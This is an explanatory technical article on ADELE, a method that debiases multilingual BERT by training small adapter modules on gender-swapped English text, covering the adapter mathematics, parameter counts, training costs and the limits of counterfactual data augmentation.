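# Adapter-based debiasing of multilingual BERT

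## Multilingual BERT and the problem of gender bias

Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, is a language model that Google released in 2018. It converts text in about a hundred languages into numbers that other programs use to classify documents, find answers in a passage or rank search results. It was trained on Wikipedia, from which it learned associations between gender and occupation along with grammar and vocabulary. Debiasing methods try to weaken such associations. Adapter-based debiasing adds small trainable modules to the model and leaves its original weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021) introduced the method as ADELE in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*. They tested it mainly on the English model BERT and then tried it on mBERT.

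### Encoders and masked language modelling

mBERT is an encoder. An encoder takes a piece of text, cuts it into tokens (whole words or fragments of words) and returns a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". Encoders do not write text, unlike the models behind chatbots, which extend a passage from left to right.

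The original English encoder in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a stack of Transformer layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens on both sides of it. The base version has 12 layers, 110 million weights and a hidden size of 768, which is the number of values in each token vector.

Training needs no human labels. In masked language modelling, the training program picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random and makes the model predict them from their context. It replaces most of the picked tokens (80%) with a special mask marker, swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves the last 10% alone. Those exceptions are there because the marker never turns up when people later use the model for a task, and Devlin and colleagues wanted to soften the mismatch. For every picked position the model outputs a probability for each entry in its vocabulary,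 and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $M$ is the set of picked positions, $x_i$ the original token at position $i$, and $\tilde{x}$ the altered text. BERT also trained on a side task, judging whether one sentence really followed another.

The loss rewards any pattern that improves the model's guesses. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he" in the training text, a model that gives "she" a higher probability near "nurse" will score better, and the loss does not distinguish this pattern from a rule of grammar.

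This first stage, called pretraining, takes a lot of computation. To use the encoder for a task, a developer adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the model, updating all its weights by training on labelled examples. Fine-tuning takes far less computation. Devlin and colleagues report that it took at most an hour on a single Google TPU, a chip for machine learning, for each of their results. Many applications can therefore use the same pretrained encoder, and they all start with its associations.

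### mBERT and XLM-R

mBERT keeps BERT's design and changes the text. As Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, describe it, the model has the same 12 layers but trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, with one vocabulary of word pieces for all of them. The input carries no marker of which language it is in. Nor does the training include any translation signal, that is, anything that would push "doctor" and its German equivalent towards similar vectors. Lauscher and colleagues used the uncased version, which ignores capital letters. Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (uncased)*, a documentation page for that version, gives its coverage as 102 languages and its vocabulary as 110,000 entries. Training drew on the smaller Wikipedias more often than their size would warrant, and on the larger ones less.

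mBERT can apply what it learns from a task in one language to the same task in another. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned it to find names of people, places and organisations in English text, then tested it on German, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 69.7 out of 100. Fine-tuning on German itself gave 82.0. This is called zero-shot transfer when, as here, the task's training examples include none in the language tested. Transfer does not depend on a shared alphabet. After fine-tuning on Urdu, mBERT labelled parts of speech in Hindi with 91% accuracy. Accuracy on the same task was only 49% from English to Japanese, and Pires and colleagues found that transfer worked best between languages with similar word order. They guessed that transfer occurs because items common to all the Wikipedias, such as numbers and web addresses, pull the words around them into a shared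 space.

XLM-R is the later encoder that researchers most often test beside mBERT. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) introduced it, keeping masked language modelling but replacing Wikipedia with a cleaned crawl of the web in 100 languages. The training data came from one crawl for English and twelve for every other language, which helped most for languages with little Wikipedia text, such as Burmese and Swahili. *skLEP* (2025), a benchmark for Slovak, reports a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens for XLM-R. It lists a base model with 12 layers, hidden size 768 and 270 million weights, and a large model with 24 layers, hidden size 1,024 and 550 million weights.

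mBERT and XLM-R are both old by the standards of 2026. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller et al., 2025) says that people generally no longer use mBERT because XLM-R improved on it, and introduces a successor to both, trained on more than 1,800 languages. Other recent encoders cover fewer languages, with 74 for mGTE, 35 for the MrBERT family (Tamayo, Lacunza et al., *MrBERT*, 2026) and 15 for EuroBERT. *NeoMME* (2026) lists EuroBERT and mmBERT among the models that brought the BERT line up to date. But mBERT is still in use. Hugging Face's *BERT community* page shows 3.24 million downloads for the uncased version and 2.05 million for the cased one. Researchers still use it as a baseline, as in *Cross-Language Speaker Attribute Prediction Using MIL and RL* (2026), and study it for its own sake, as in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026). *Multiple-Debias*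 (Liang, Zeng et al., 2026) compared ways of debiasing multilingual encoders on two models, mBERT and XLM-R.

### What gender bias means in an encoder

The simplest way to look for bias is to mask a profession and read the model's predictions. Hugging Face's documentation does this with "The man worked as a ___", for which the uncased mBERT's top five completions are teacher (7.9%), lawyer (6.3%), farmer (3.4%), journalist (3.2%) and carpenter (3.1%). For "The Black woman worked as a ___", the top four are nurse (7.0%), teacher, lawyer and "slave" (3.1%). The contrast is ugly, but it doesn't isolate gender bias, because the second sentence changes race as well as gender, and a proper test would change only the gendered word.

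Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, define gender bias as unbalanced behaviour of a model with respect to a specific gender. One can measure this in an encoder by checking whether its word predictions change when "man" becomes "woman" in a sentence that gives no reason for the change, or whether its vectors for a profession lie closer to those for one gender. Most of the research considers only two genders, a restriction that Lauscher and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

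Some of these associations are accurate. Most nurses are women, and one might argue that a model that predicts words should reflect that. For this reason, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, call what they measure "gendered correlations" rather than "bias". They worry about how a system uses the correlation. When a sentence contains evidence about who "she" refers to, the model should rely on that evidence rather than on the usual gender of the job.

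Gender bias in a deployed system causes two kinds of harm, a distinction that *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) takes from the researcher Kate Crawford. Representational harm is the demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group, as when a program keeps completing sentences about women with a narrow set of jobs. Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of opportunities or resources.

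Allocational harm is easiest to trace in recruitment. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and trained classifiers to identify each person's occupation from the rest of the text. For each occupation, they compared how often the classifier was right about women and about men. The correlation between this gap and the share of women in the occupation was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the classifier. Deleting first names and pronouns reduced it only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

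Such a gap makes an imbalance worse. Suppose that 30 of 100 surgeons are women, and that a classifier recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men. It finds 18 women and 56 men, so a recruiter who relies on it gets a list that is 24% female, although 30% of the surgeons are women. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that whenever an under-represented group has the lower recognition rate, its share of the correct results is smaller than its share of the occupation.

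Those classifiers predate BERT, but García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, found a similar problem in recent multilingual models. They took job titles in Spanish, German, French and Portuguese, which often mark gender, and had each model rank a fixed list of jobs by similarity to the masculine form and then to the feminine. With the multilingual encoder E5, the top 20 for the Spanish "abogado" (male lawyer) included two assistant or associate posts, while the top 20 for "abogada" (female lawyer) included eight posts at that level or below, some of them internships. This was E5's worst Spanish pair. Its masculine and feminine rankings in Spanish had an average overlap score of 0.91, where 1 means identical lists and 0.5 means a complete reversal.

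Neither experiment involved mBERT. Hugging Face's documentation asserts that the bias in mBERT will affect every fine-tuned version of it, but offers no test. The recruitment studies make the concern reasonable, but how much of an encoder's bias carries over has to be measured for each task. For a long time, few studies measured bias outside English. *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings* (Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram, 2023) still described research on these biases as primarily about English, although the models served speakers of many other languages.

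### Why not retrain the whole model?

Before ADELE, the training-based remedies changed every weight in the encoder. The more thorough one, retraining from scratch, repeats all of pretraining on altered text. Webster and colleagues did this for BERT in 2020, using text in which a program had swapped gendered words, and released the result as one of the Zari models. The lighter remedy, full fine-tuning, starts from the finished encoder and continues masked language modelling on a smaller body of altered text.

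In 2021, Lauscher and colleagues objected that these methods require too much computation and risk destroying knowledge the model gained in pretraining. These objections do not apply equally to both methods.

Computing demands are mainly a reason to avoid retraining from scratch, and alone are a weak reason to avoid full fine-tuning of an encoder as small as mBERT. Someone who retrains from scratch and wants to treat gender, race and religion separately needs a new pretrained model for each, and another whenever the definition of the bias changes. Fatemi and colleagues judged training a gender-neutral model from scratch to be out of reach for most organisations. Full fine-tuning is much less demanding. Lauscher and colleagues concede in a footnote that it may still be feasible for a model of BERT's size, and describe it as prohibitive for much larger models such as GPT-3. In 2026, Liang and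 colleagues still called full fine-tuning time-consuming and resource-intensive, but they ran their own experiments, including full fine-tuning of mBERT, on a single consumer graphics card.

Full fine-tuning on a narrow selection of sentences can make a trained model lose earlier knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining from scratch on a full-sized corpus avoids this because the model has no earlier knowledge to lose. Lauscher and colleagues raised forgetting as a risk, and a month later Fatemi and colleagues published a direct test of it on RoBERTa, an English relative of BERT. They updated all the model's weights using 6.1 gigabytes of Wikipedia sentences about professions, each with a gender-swapped copy. RoBERTa's original training text was 160 gigabytes. After the update, the model's average score on GLUE, a standard collection of English language tasks, fell from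 86.5 to 80.2.

Most of that fall came from two tasks with few training examples. The score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical dropped from 64.1 to 38.9, and the score on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 78.4 to 60.2. Scores barely changed on tasks with plenty of examples, falling by half a point on a much larger inference test, for example. Forgetting did occur in this experiment, and it mattered most to developers with little labelled data, which is a common situation outside English.

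ADELE inserts an adapter, a small two-layer network, into each layer of the pretrained encoder. Training on the gender-swapped text updates only the adapters, while the encoder's weights stay frozen.

Freezing the original model guarantees that it can be recovered by removing the adapters, but not that it works as well with them in place. Fatemi and colleagues froze all of RoBERTa and trained only new vectors for the names of professions, yet the GLUE average still fell to 83.3, about half the loss from updating everything. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether adapters can reduce bias without a similar loss, and whether so small an addition can reduce it as much as retraining the whole model. For mBERT, they must also test whether debiasing transfers between languages. The debiasing text in ADELE was entirely English, in the hope that its effect would transfer to other languages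 as readily as named-entity recognition had transferred from English to German.

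## How an adapter changes a frozen model

An adapter computes a correction to each token's vector and adds it before the vector leaves a Transformer layer. The idea came from computer vision. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues applied it to BERT in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) so that one model could serve many tasks without a full copy for each. On GLUE, their adapters averaged 80.0 against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training only 3.6% as many weights per task. Lauscher and colleagues used this kind of adapter in ADELE.

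### One token's path through a layer

Each of mBERT's 12 layers receives a token, such as "nurse", as a vector of 768 numbers. The first of the layer's two parts, attention, gathers information from the other tokens in the sentence. The layer adds the result to the incoming vector and normalises the sum, rescaling the numbers to a standard mean and spread. This gives the vector $x$.

The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately and turns $x$ into another vector, $r$. An unmodified layer then adds the two and normalises again:

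$$h = \text{LayerNorm}(x + r).$$

Without an adapter, $h$ is the layer's output and goes straight to the next layer. ADELE puts an adapter in between, which computes

$$\text{Adapter}(h, r) = U \cdot g(D \cdot h) + r.$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $h$ is the normalised vector that the original layer would have passed on.
- $r$, the residual, is the output of the feed-forward network before the addition and normalisation.
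- $D$, the down-projection, is a matrix of $m$ rows and $d$ columns that compresses $h$ from $d$ numbers to $m$.
- $g$ is a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
- $U$, the up-projection, is a matrix of $d$ rows and $m$ columns that expands the result back to $d$ numbers.

Here $d$ is the hidden size, 768 in mBERT, and $m$ is the bottleneck size, 48 in ADELE. Lauscher and colleagues write $h$ for both the hidden size and the vector. Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020) had used the formula slightly earlier, in *MAD-X*, for adapters that specialise a multilingual model in one language.

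The layer still has to finish its work. It adds $x$ to the adapter's output and applies its normalisation a second time, with the same pretrained values, so the vector that finally leaves is

$$y = \text{LayerNorm}(x + r + U \cdot g(D \cdot h)).$$

This differs from the original $h$ only by the last term inside the brackets, so if that term is zero, $y$ equals $h$ exactly. The adapter adds back $r$ rather than $h$ because adding $h$ would change the layer's output even if the adapter contributed nothing.

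Training starts close to this zero point. Houlsby and colleagues drew the initial adapter weights at random around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Smaller standard deviations worked equally well, but much larger ones hurt accuracy, and the model could fail to train at all.

### A worked example

Take a hidden size of 4 and a bottleneck size of 2, and let normalisation simply subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. (Real layers also apply a learned scale and shift.) Suppose that

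$$x = (1, -1, -1, 1), \qquad r = (2, 2, 4, 0).$$

Their sum is $(3, 1, 3, 1)$, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so $h = (1, -1, 1, -1)$. Now give the adapter these weights:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

1. The down-projection gives $D \cdot h = (2, -1)$.
2. ReLU turns this into $(2, 0)$.
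3. The up-projection gives the correction, $(-1, 1, 0, 0)$.
4. Adding $r$ gives the adapter's output, $(1, 3, 4, 0)$.
5. Adding $x$ gives $(2, 2, 3, 1)$, which normalises to about $(0, 0, 1.41, -1.41)$.

The original layer would have passed on $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. If the gap between the first two numbers had carried a gender association, this adapter would have removed it. The correction to the last two numbers was zero, but they changed as well because normalisation rescales the whole vector.

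The correction also depends on the token. A token with $h = (-1, 1, 1, -1)$ produces $(0, 1)$ in the bottleneck, and its correction is $(0, 0, 1, -1)$. Without the non-linear function, the adapter would apply one fixed linear map to every token.

Only the adapter's correction passes through the bottleneck. The original information, including gender information, travels around it in $x$ and $r$, and reaches the next layer unless the adapter learns to cancel it. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) instead describes the bottleneck roughly as a filter, in which compression forces the model to discard irrelevant information and balanced training text makes gender irrelevant. The bottleneck does limit the variety of corrections. With $m = 48$, an adapter can only push vectors along combinations of 48 directions in a space of 768.

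### One adapter per layer or two

Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in every layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network. Each adapter takes the output of the preceding component directly as input, so the second compresses $r$, whereas ADELE's adapter compresses $h$. They also trained new normalisation parameters for each task.

In *AdapterFusion*, Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020) varied the number and position of the adapters, the normalisation steps, the residual connections, the bottleneck size and the non-linear function. They tested the combinations on sentiment analysis, commonsense question answering and argument classification. A single adapter after the feed-forward network, with the layer's pretrained normalisation both before and after it, performed best on all three tasks. ADELE uses this design.

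Lauscher and colleagues said they chose the single adapter because it needs fewer weights and had performed slightly better on a wide range of tasks. It does need fewer weights, since each layer has one adapter instead of two. The evidence that it performs better is weaker. Pfeiffer and colleagues called the two designs "on-par", and across their 16 tasks the single adapter averaged slightly lower accuracy than the Houlsby design, with 76.05% against 76.32% for BERT and 80.83% against 81.18% for RoBERTa. These gaps are small compared with the variation between repeated runs on some of the tasks, so the single adapter is best seen as an equally good design at half the size.

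All of those scores measure task accuracy, and the best position for one purpose may not suit another. *Towards Optimal Adapter Placement for Efficient Transfer Learning* (2024) reports an experiment that placed one adapter at a time in each of 24 positions in a Transformer. These adapters ran in parallel with the layer's own parts instead of after them. Early layers worked best for SVHN, a task of reading house numbers in photographs, but worst for Clevr-Count, which involves counting objects in a picture. ADELE doesn't have to pick a layer because it puts an adapter in all 12, but the adapter's position within each layer comes from experience with other tasks.

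Houlsby and colleagues also measured how much each layer's adapters contributed by removing some after training and retesting BERT. Removing any single layer's adapters lowered accuracy by at most 2%. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing the adapters from the first five layers made almost no difference, but removing all of them cut accuracy to 37%, about what a program would get by always giving the most common answer. Each adapter therefore had a small effect, and these effects built up through the layers.

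### Counting the weights

Each of ADELE's adapters has two matrices of 768 × 48 weights, and BERT Base has 12 layers, so the total is

$$12 \times 2 \times 768 \times 48 = 884{,}736.$$

Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) report in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* that BERT Base has 109,514,298 weights, so the adapters are about 0.8% of its size. Software normally also adds a bias, a set of constants, to the result of each matrix multiplication. Including biases, Houlsby and colleagues count $2md + d + m$ weights per adapter, which raises the total to 894,528, still about 0.8% of BERT Base.

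The same adapters fit mBERT because it has the same layers as English BERT, but mBERT is a bigger model. The uncased version, which Lauscher and colleagues used, has about 168 million weights. This estimate comes from the file listing in Hugging Face's *bert-base-multilingual-uncased*, which shows 672 megabytes of weights, at four bytes each. *Load What You Need* (Abdaoui, Pradel and Sigel, 2020) gives 178 million for the cased version, more than half of them in the vocabulary table. This table stores a vector of 768 numbers for every vocabulary entry, and mBERT's vocabulary is several times larger than the English model's 30,000 entries. The figure of 110 million for uncased mBERT in Hugging Face's *Pretrained models* list therefore can't be right, since it is the same as the figure for English BERT.

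ADELE's adapters therefore come to about 0.53% of uncased mBERT, or 0.50% of the cased version. These percentages are lower than for English BERT because mBERT has a larger vocabulary table. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports that mBERT's 12 layers have 86 million weights, with the rest in the vocabulary table. English BERT's layers are the same size, so the adapters are about 1% of the size of the layers they modify in both models. The lower percentage for mBERT as a whole doesn't mean that the adapters have less influence there.

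A reader who compares papers should watch out for the number 48. In ADELE it is the bottleneck size. In Xie and Lukasiewicz it is the reduction factor, the number by which one divides the hidden size to get the bottleneck size, so their bottleneck is only $768 / 48 = 16$. Their adapters have

$$12 \times (2 \times 768 \times 16 + 768 + 16) = 304{,}320$$

weights, biases included, or about a third as many as ADELE's. To make matters worse, they use the letter $r$ for the reduction factor, while in ADELE's formula it is the residual.

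ADELE's reduction factor is $768 / 48 = 16$. BERT Base has about 124 times as many weights as its adapters, and uncased mBERT about 190 times as many. Lauscher and colleagues therefore understate the difference when they describe the reduction factor as the gain in parameter efficiency over full fine-tuning.

The exact bottleneck size seems to matter little for ordinary tasks. Pfeiffer and colleagues tried sizes of 384, 48 and 12 with BERT and got average accuracies of 76.39%, 76.05% and 75.73%. With RoBERTa, size 384 did worse than 48, averaging 78.63% against 80.83%.

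### What freezing preserves

*Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for these methods, describes the training of an adapter as a search for

$$\Phi^* = \arg\min_{\Phi} L(\Theta, \Phi),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the pretrained weights, $\Phi$ for the new ones and $L$ for the training loss. Only $\Phi$ varies.

Because the original weights are frozen, removing the adapters recovers the original model, with the same output for every input. The adapters can also be stored in a separate file. At four bytes per weight, ADELE's adapters would take up about 3.5 megabytes, compared with 672 megabytes for mBERT.

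Removing the adapters restores the original model only under two conditions. First, everything that training changed must be undone, which in the Houlsby design means restoring the old normalisation values as well as removing the adapters. Second, the base model must have stayed frozen. In some of their tests, Lauscher and colleagues added a classifier to the debiased BERT and fine-tuned all the weights, after which removing the adapters no longer restores the original. A classifier can also come to depend on the adapters. This probably explains why accuracy collapsed when Houlsby and colleagues removed all of theirs, since they had trained the classifier on corrected vectors and then gave it uncorrected ones.

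Freezing the original weights does not guarantee that the model will behave the same once adapters are added. Lauscher and colleagues write that freezing preserves all the knowledge from pretraining, which is true of the weights but not necessarily of the outputs. If the first layer's adapter changes the vector for "nurse", attention in the second layer mixes the changed vector into those of the other tokens. By the last layer, every vector may differ from the original, and the frozen weights may be applied to inputs unlike those in pretraining.

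In mBERT, the change also affects every language. Since the input carries no language marker, a Turkish sentence passes through the same $D$ and $U$ as an English one. An adapter trained on English can therefore reduce bias in Turkish, but it can also harm the model's handling of Turkish in ways that would never show up in English training text.

### Why training still passes through the frozen layers

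Training less than 1% of the weights doesn't cut the training time to less than 1%. To adjust a weight, the training program needs its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. The loss comes from the model's predictions, at the top of the stack. A weight in the first layer's adapter affects it only through layers 2 to 12. If $y_k$ is the output of layer $k$, the gradient for the first adapter's up-projection is, by the chain rule,

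$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial U_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{12}} \cdot \frac{\partial y_{12}}{\partial y_{11}} \cdots \frac{\partial y_2}{\partial y_1} \cdot \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial U_1}.$$

Each factor in the middle depends on a layer's frozen weights. The program doesn't update those weights, but it still has to use them in the calculation.

In full fine-tuning, each weight matrix takes part in three multiplications of about the same size: one computes the layer's output, one passes the gradient back to the layer below, and one finds the gradient for the matrix itself. Freezing the matrix removes only the last, so roughly two thirds of the computation remains. Adapter training also saves a little because the backward pass can stop at the first adapter, before it reaches the first layer's attention or the vocabulary table.

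The savings in memory are larger. Lauscher and colleagues trained with Adam, a standard algorithm that keeps two running averages for every weight it updates. At four bytes per number, these averages and the gradients would take about 2 gigabytes for all of uncased mBERT and about 11 megabytes for the adapters. The program must still hold the model itself and many of the intermediate results from each layer. Xie and Lukasiewicz found adapters more efficient than full fine-tuning in both time and memory.

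Adapters sit inside the frozen model, so training them requires backpropagating through frozen layers. Training only a new output layer on top of the model avoids this but is much less effective. In the 16-task comparison by Pfeiffer and colleagues, it averaged 64.17% accuracy, against 75.51% for full fine-tuning and 76.05% for single adapters.

### Software

Lauscher and colleagues built ADELE with AdapterHub, a framework for training and sharing adapters. Its current library, Adapters, is an add-on to Hugging Face's Transformers and replaces adapter-transformers. AdapterHub's *Adapter Configuration* lists ADELE's design as `SeqBnConfig` and the Houlsby design as `DoubleSeqBnConfig`. Both have a default reduction factor of 16, which for mBERT gives ADELE's bottleneck size of 48. Because the setting is a reduction factor rather than a size, a user who enters 48 gets the smaller adapters of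 Xie and Lukasiewicz.

FairLangProc, the Python package by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, implements ADELE in a class called `DebiasAdapter`, with the same single-adapter design. Its example swaps the gendered words in film reviews, then trains English BERT to classify the reviews as positive or negative. The original method instead trains the adapters with masked language modelling on general text, before any task-specific training.

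## Training the adapter on gender-swapped text

ADELE trains its adapters on English text and gender-swapped copies generated by a program. Two groups developed this technique independently. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, applied it to systems that work out which person a pronoun refers to. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, defined it more generally and named it counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). Lauscher and colleagues chose CDA because it had worked well before and required no change to the model or the training procedure.

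### The swapping procedure

CDA needs a corpus $S$ and a list $T$ of word pairs, such as he–she and actor–actress. From these, a program builds a second corpus, $S'$:

1. Take a sentence from $S$ and look for words that appear in $T$.
2. Replace each of them with its partner.
3. Add the new sentence to $S'$.

The model then trains on both corpora together, $S \cup S'$. Three sentences show how this works and where it fails:

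- "He is a doctor" becomes "She is a doctor".
- "The actress thanked her husband" becomes "The actor thanked his wife", which takes three pairs from the list.
- "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "His teacher was proud of him". A program with a single entry for "her" produces either "His teacher was proud of his" or "Him teacher was proud of him".

The third sentence comes from Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*. Swapping in the opposite direction has the same problem, since "his" in "The book is his" must become "hers" rather than "her". Zhao and colleagues solved the problem of "her" by using part-of-speech tags to distinguish the possessive from the object pronoun, as did Lu and colleagues. Lauscher and colleagues added the pair his–her to an existing list but describe no tagging step, so ADELE's training text probably contains some similar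 errors.

Names also make swapping harder. Swapping "queen" in a sentence about Queen Elizabeth gives "King Elizabeth", so Lu and colleagues left gendered words alone when they referred to a named person. Hall Maudslay and colleagues pointed out that this rule can strengthen bias. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and then refers to him as "he", the rule prevents the swap, so the same sentence enters the training text twice and strengthens the link between "he" and "executive". They swapped the names as well, using 2,500 male and 2,500 female first names from US records, paired by how common each name was and how strongly it belonged to one gender. ADELE's list has no first names, so its program would keep "Tom" and change "he" to "she".

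Other swaps are grammatical but absurd. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example "he has hot flashes because of menopause". The word pairs themselves can also be doubtful. Lu and colleagues' hand-compiled list pairs "governor" with "matron" and "manager" with "manageress". Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that the second pair may be harmful because it treats "manager" as masculine, when most people now use it for either gender.

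The faulty sentences that naive gender swaps produce may matter less than one would expect. Lu and colleagues trained one small language model on text with naive swaps and another on text with careful swaps, which handled "her" and named people correctly. The naive swaps reduced their measure of occupational bias by 85% and the careful swaps by 46%. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting new text, was 83.39 without swaps and less than one point higher with either kind. But the bias test used the same naive swaps, which favoured the model trained on them, and the training set had only 36,718 sentences.

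### The training objective

ADELE applies the masked-word loss from pretraining to both corpora and adjusts only the adapters' weights, $\Phi$:

$$\Phi^* = \arg\min_{\Phi} \sum_{x \in S \cup S'} \left( -\frac{1}{|M_x|} \sum_{i \in M_x} \log p_{\Theta,\Phi}(x_i \mid \tilde{x}) \right),$$

where $M_x$ is the set of hidden positions in sentence $x$. Xie and Lukasiewicz use an equivalent objective for their adapters. Nothing in the formula mentions gender, and no term penalises a stereotype. Any reduction in bias has to come from the balance of the text.

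Suppose that $S$ contains 100 sentences of the form "___ is a doctor", 80 with "he" and 20 with "she". Let the model give "he" the probability $q$ and "she" the probability $1 - q$, ignoring all other words. Its average loss on the hidden pronoun is

$$-0.8 \log q - 0.2 \log (1 - q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.8$. The swapped copies add 20 sentences with "he" and 80 with "she", making 100 of each. The loss becomes

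$$-0.5 \log q - 0.5 \log (1 - q),$$

and the lowest point moves to $q = 0.5$. On the balanced text, a model that sticks to 0.8 has a loss of 0.92, against 0.69 for one that treats the pronouns equally. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the adapters, so it pushes the model towards equal treatment.

The same thing happens when the profession is the hidden word. Suppose $S$ has 1,000 sentences beginning "He is a", of which 80 continue with "doctor", and 500 beginning "She is a", of which 20 continue with "doctor". The best prediction then gives "doctor" a probability of 8% after "he" and 4% after "she". Adding the swapped copies brings the total to 1,500 sentences for each pronoun, with "doctor" in 100 of each, so the best prediction becomes 6.7% for both.

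This argument holds only if every swap is reversible, and the "her" problem means that some are not. If a text contains "proud of him" 50 times and "proud of her" 50 times, and a program changes "him" to "her" but "her" to "his", the original and swapped texts together contain 50 cases of "him", 100 of "her" and 50 of the ungrammatical "his". CDA has then introduced an imbalance into text that was balanced.

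CDA also balances contexts that aren't stereotyped. For example, it adds a copy of "She is pregnant" with "he", so training pushes the model to give the two pronouns equal probability there too. In practice, an adapter won't reach equal probabilities in every context, because it can make only a limited range of corrections to a model that has already learned from the unbalanced text.

### ADELE's training recipe

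For the corpus, Lauscher and colleagues combined English Wikipedia with BookCorpus, a collection of novels, as in BERT's own pretraining. They kept a random third of it, on the grounds that they were training only the adapters. Their word list came from Zhao and colleagues, who had paid crowd workers to rewrite phrases so that they referred to the other gender, and had then extracted the words that changed. To this Lauscher and colleagues added his–her, himself–herself and male–female, for a total of 193 pairs. The settings were as follows:

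| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Sentences, including swapped copies | 105,306,803 |
| Word pairs | 193 |
| Share of tokens masked | 15% |
| Passes through the text (epochs) | 2 |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Learning rate | $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$, constant |

If each training example is one sentence, this comes to about 13 million updates to the adapters' weights. The corpus has an odd number of sentences, so it can't contain every sentence twice. Presumably, sentences with no listed word were not copied. Webster and colleagues, by contrast, copied such sentences unchanged when they retrained BERT from scratch.

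The order of the text may also matter. ADELE trains its adapters on the original sentences first and the swapped ones second, so training ends on text with reversed stereotypes. Webster and colleagues had continued BERT's training on swapped sentences alone. That changed the model's gender associations more than training on both kinds did, but it sometimes overcorrected, so that professions became associated with the opposite gender from before. ADELE's procedure is less extreme because it includes the original text, but the last part of its training also uses only swapped sentences. Lauscher and colleagues found a reversed bias on one of their English tests, but without a run on shuffled text, there is no way to tell whether the order caused it.

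Hall Maudslay and colleagues proposed substitution, which swaps each document with a probability of one half and keeps only the result. This would avoid the question of order and keep the corpus the same size. Word frequencies would also look more natural than in a text where nearly everything occurs twice. ADELE kept both versions of each swapped sentence.

### Stereotypes outside the word list

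CDA balances only the words on its list. Webster and colleagues measured the consequences by having a model complete sentences about people and counting the completions that appeared significantly more often with one gender. Retraining BERT Large on swapped text cut the average count from 1.0 to 0.1 when the sentences used gendered nouns from the list, such as "the poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 when they used first names, which were not on the list.

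In a follow-up experiment, Webster and colleagues tested whether CDA also affects words it doesn't replace. They continued BERT's training on text in which a program had replaced first names beginning with A to M, choosing the gender of each new name at random. The count for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2. It fell much less for words the program had left alone, from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z and from 1.1 to 0.8 for gendered nouns. The researchers took this as a sign that CDA weakens a context's link to the concept of gender, not just to particular words. Part of the effect on the replaced names may have little to do with gender, because using new names of the same gender cut the count to 2.5, about as much as using names of the opposite gender (2.6).

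A stereotype can also remain in the words around the swapped one. "The nurse straightened her skirt" becomes "The nurse straightened his skirt", but "nurse" appears near "skirt" in both copies. Hall Maudslay and colleagues call this indirect bias and give the example of "football" and "business", which can become associated because both often appear near masculine words. They studied word embeddings, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector. After plain CDA, words with the same gender leaning still clustered together. Swapping first names as well made the clusters about half as pure, but even with the best variant, a classifier trained on Wikipedia embeddings could recover the original leaning of 88.9% of the words. Some of these links are worth keeping, such as the one between engineers and cars, because engineers of any gender may work with cars.

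In some of these experiments, plain CDA did little to reduce even direct associations. One test measured how much more closely maths words were related to male words, and art words to female ones. CDA cut the effect size from 1.32 to 0.67 in embeddings trained on newspaper text, but only from 1.64 to 1.58 in those trained on Wikipedia. Swapping names as well lowered the Wikipedia figure to 1.06. Encoders handle words differently, so these results may not carry over to mBERT, but they are a reason to measure the effect of CDA on each model rather than infer it from the word counts.

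### Only two genders

The list of word pairs builds a binary view of gender into the algorithm. It matches each masculine word with one feminine word, so the algorithm can only swap masculine words for feminine ones or the reverse. Lauscher and colleagues say they used this scheme because the available bias tests are also binary, and they support work on resources for other gender identities.

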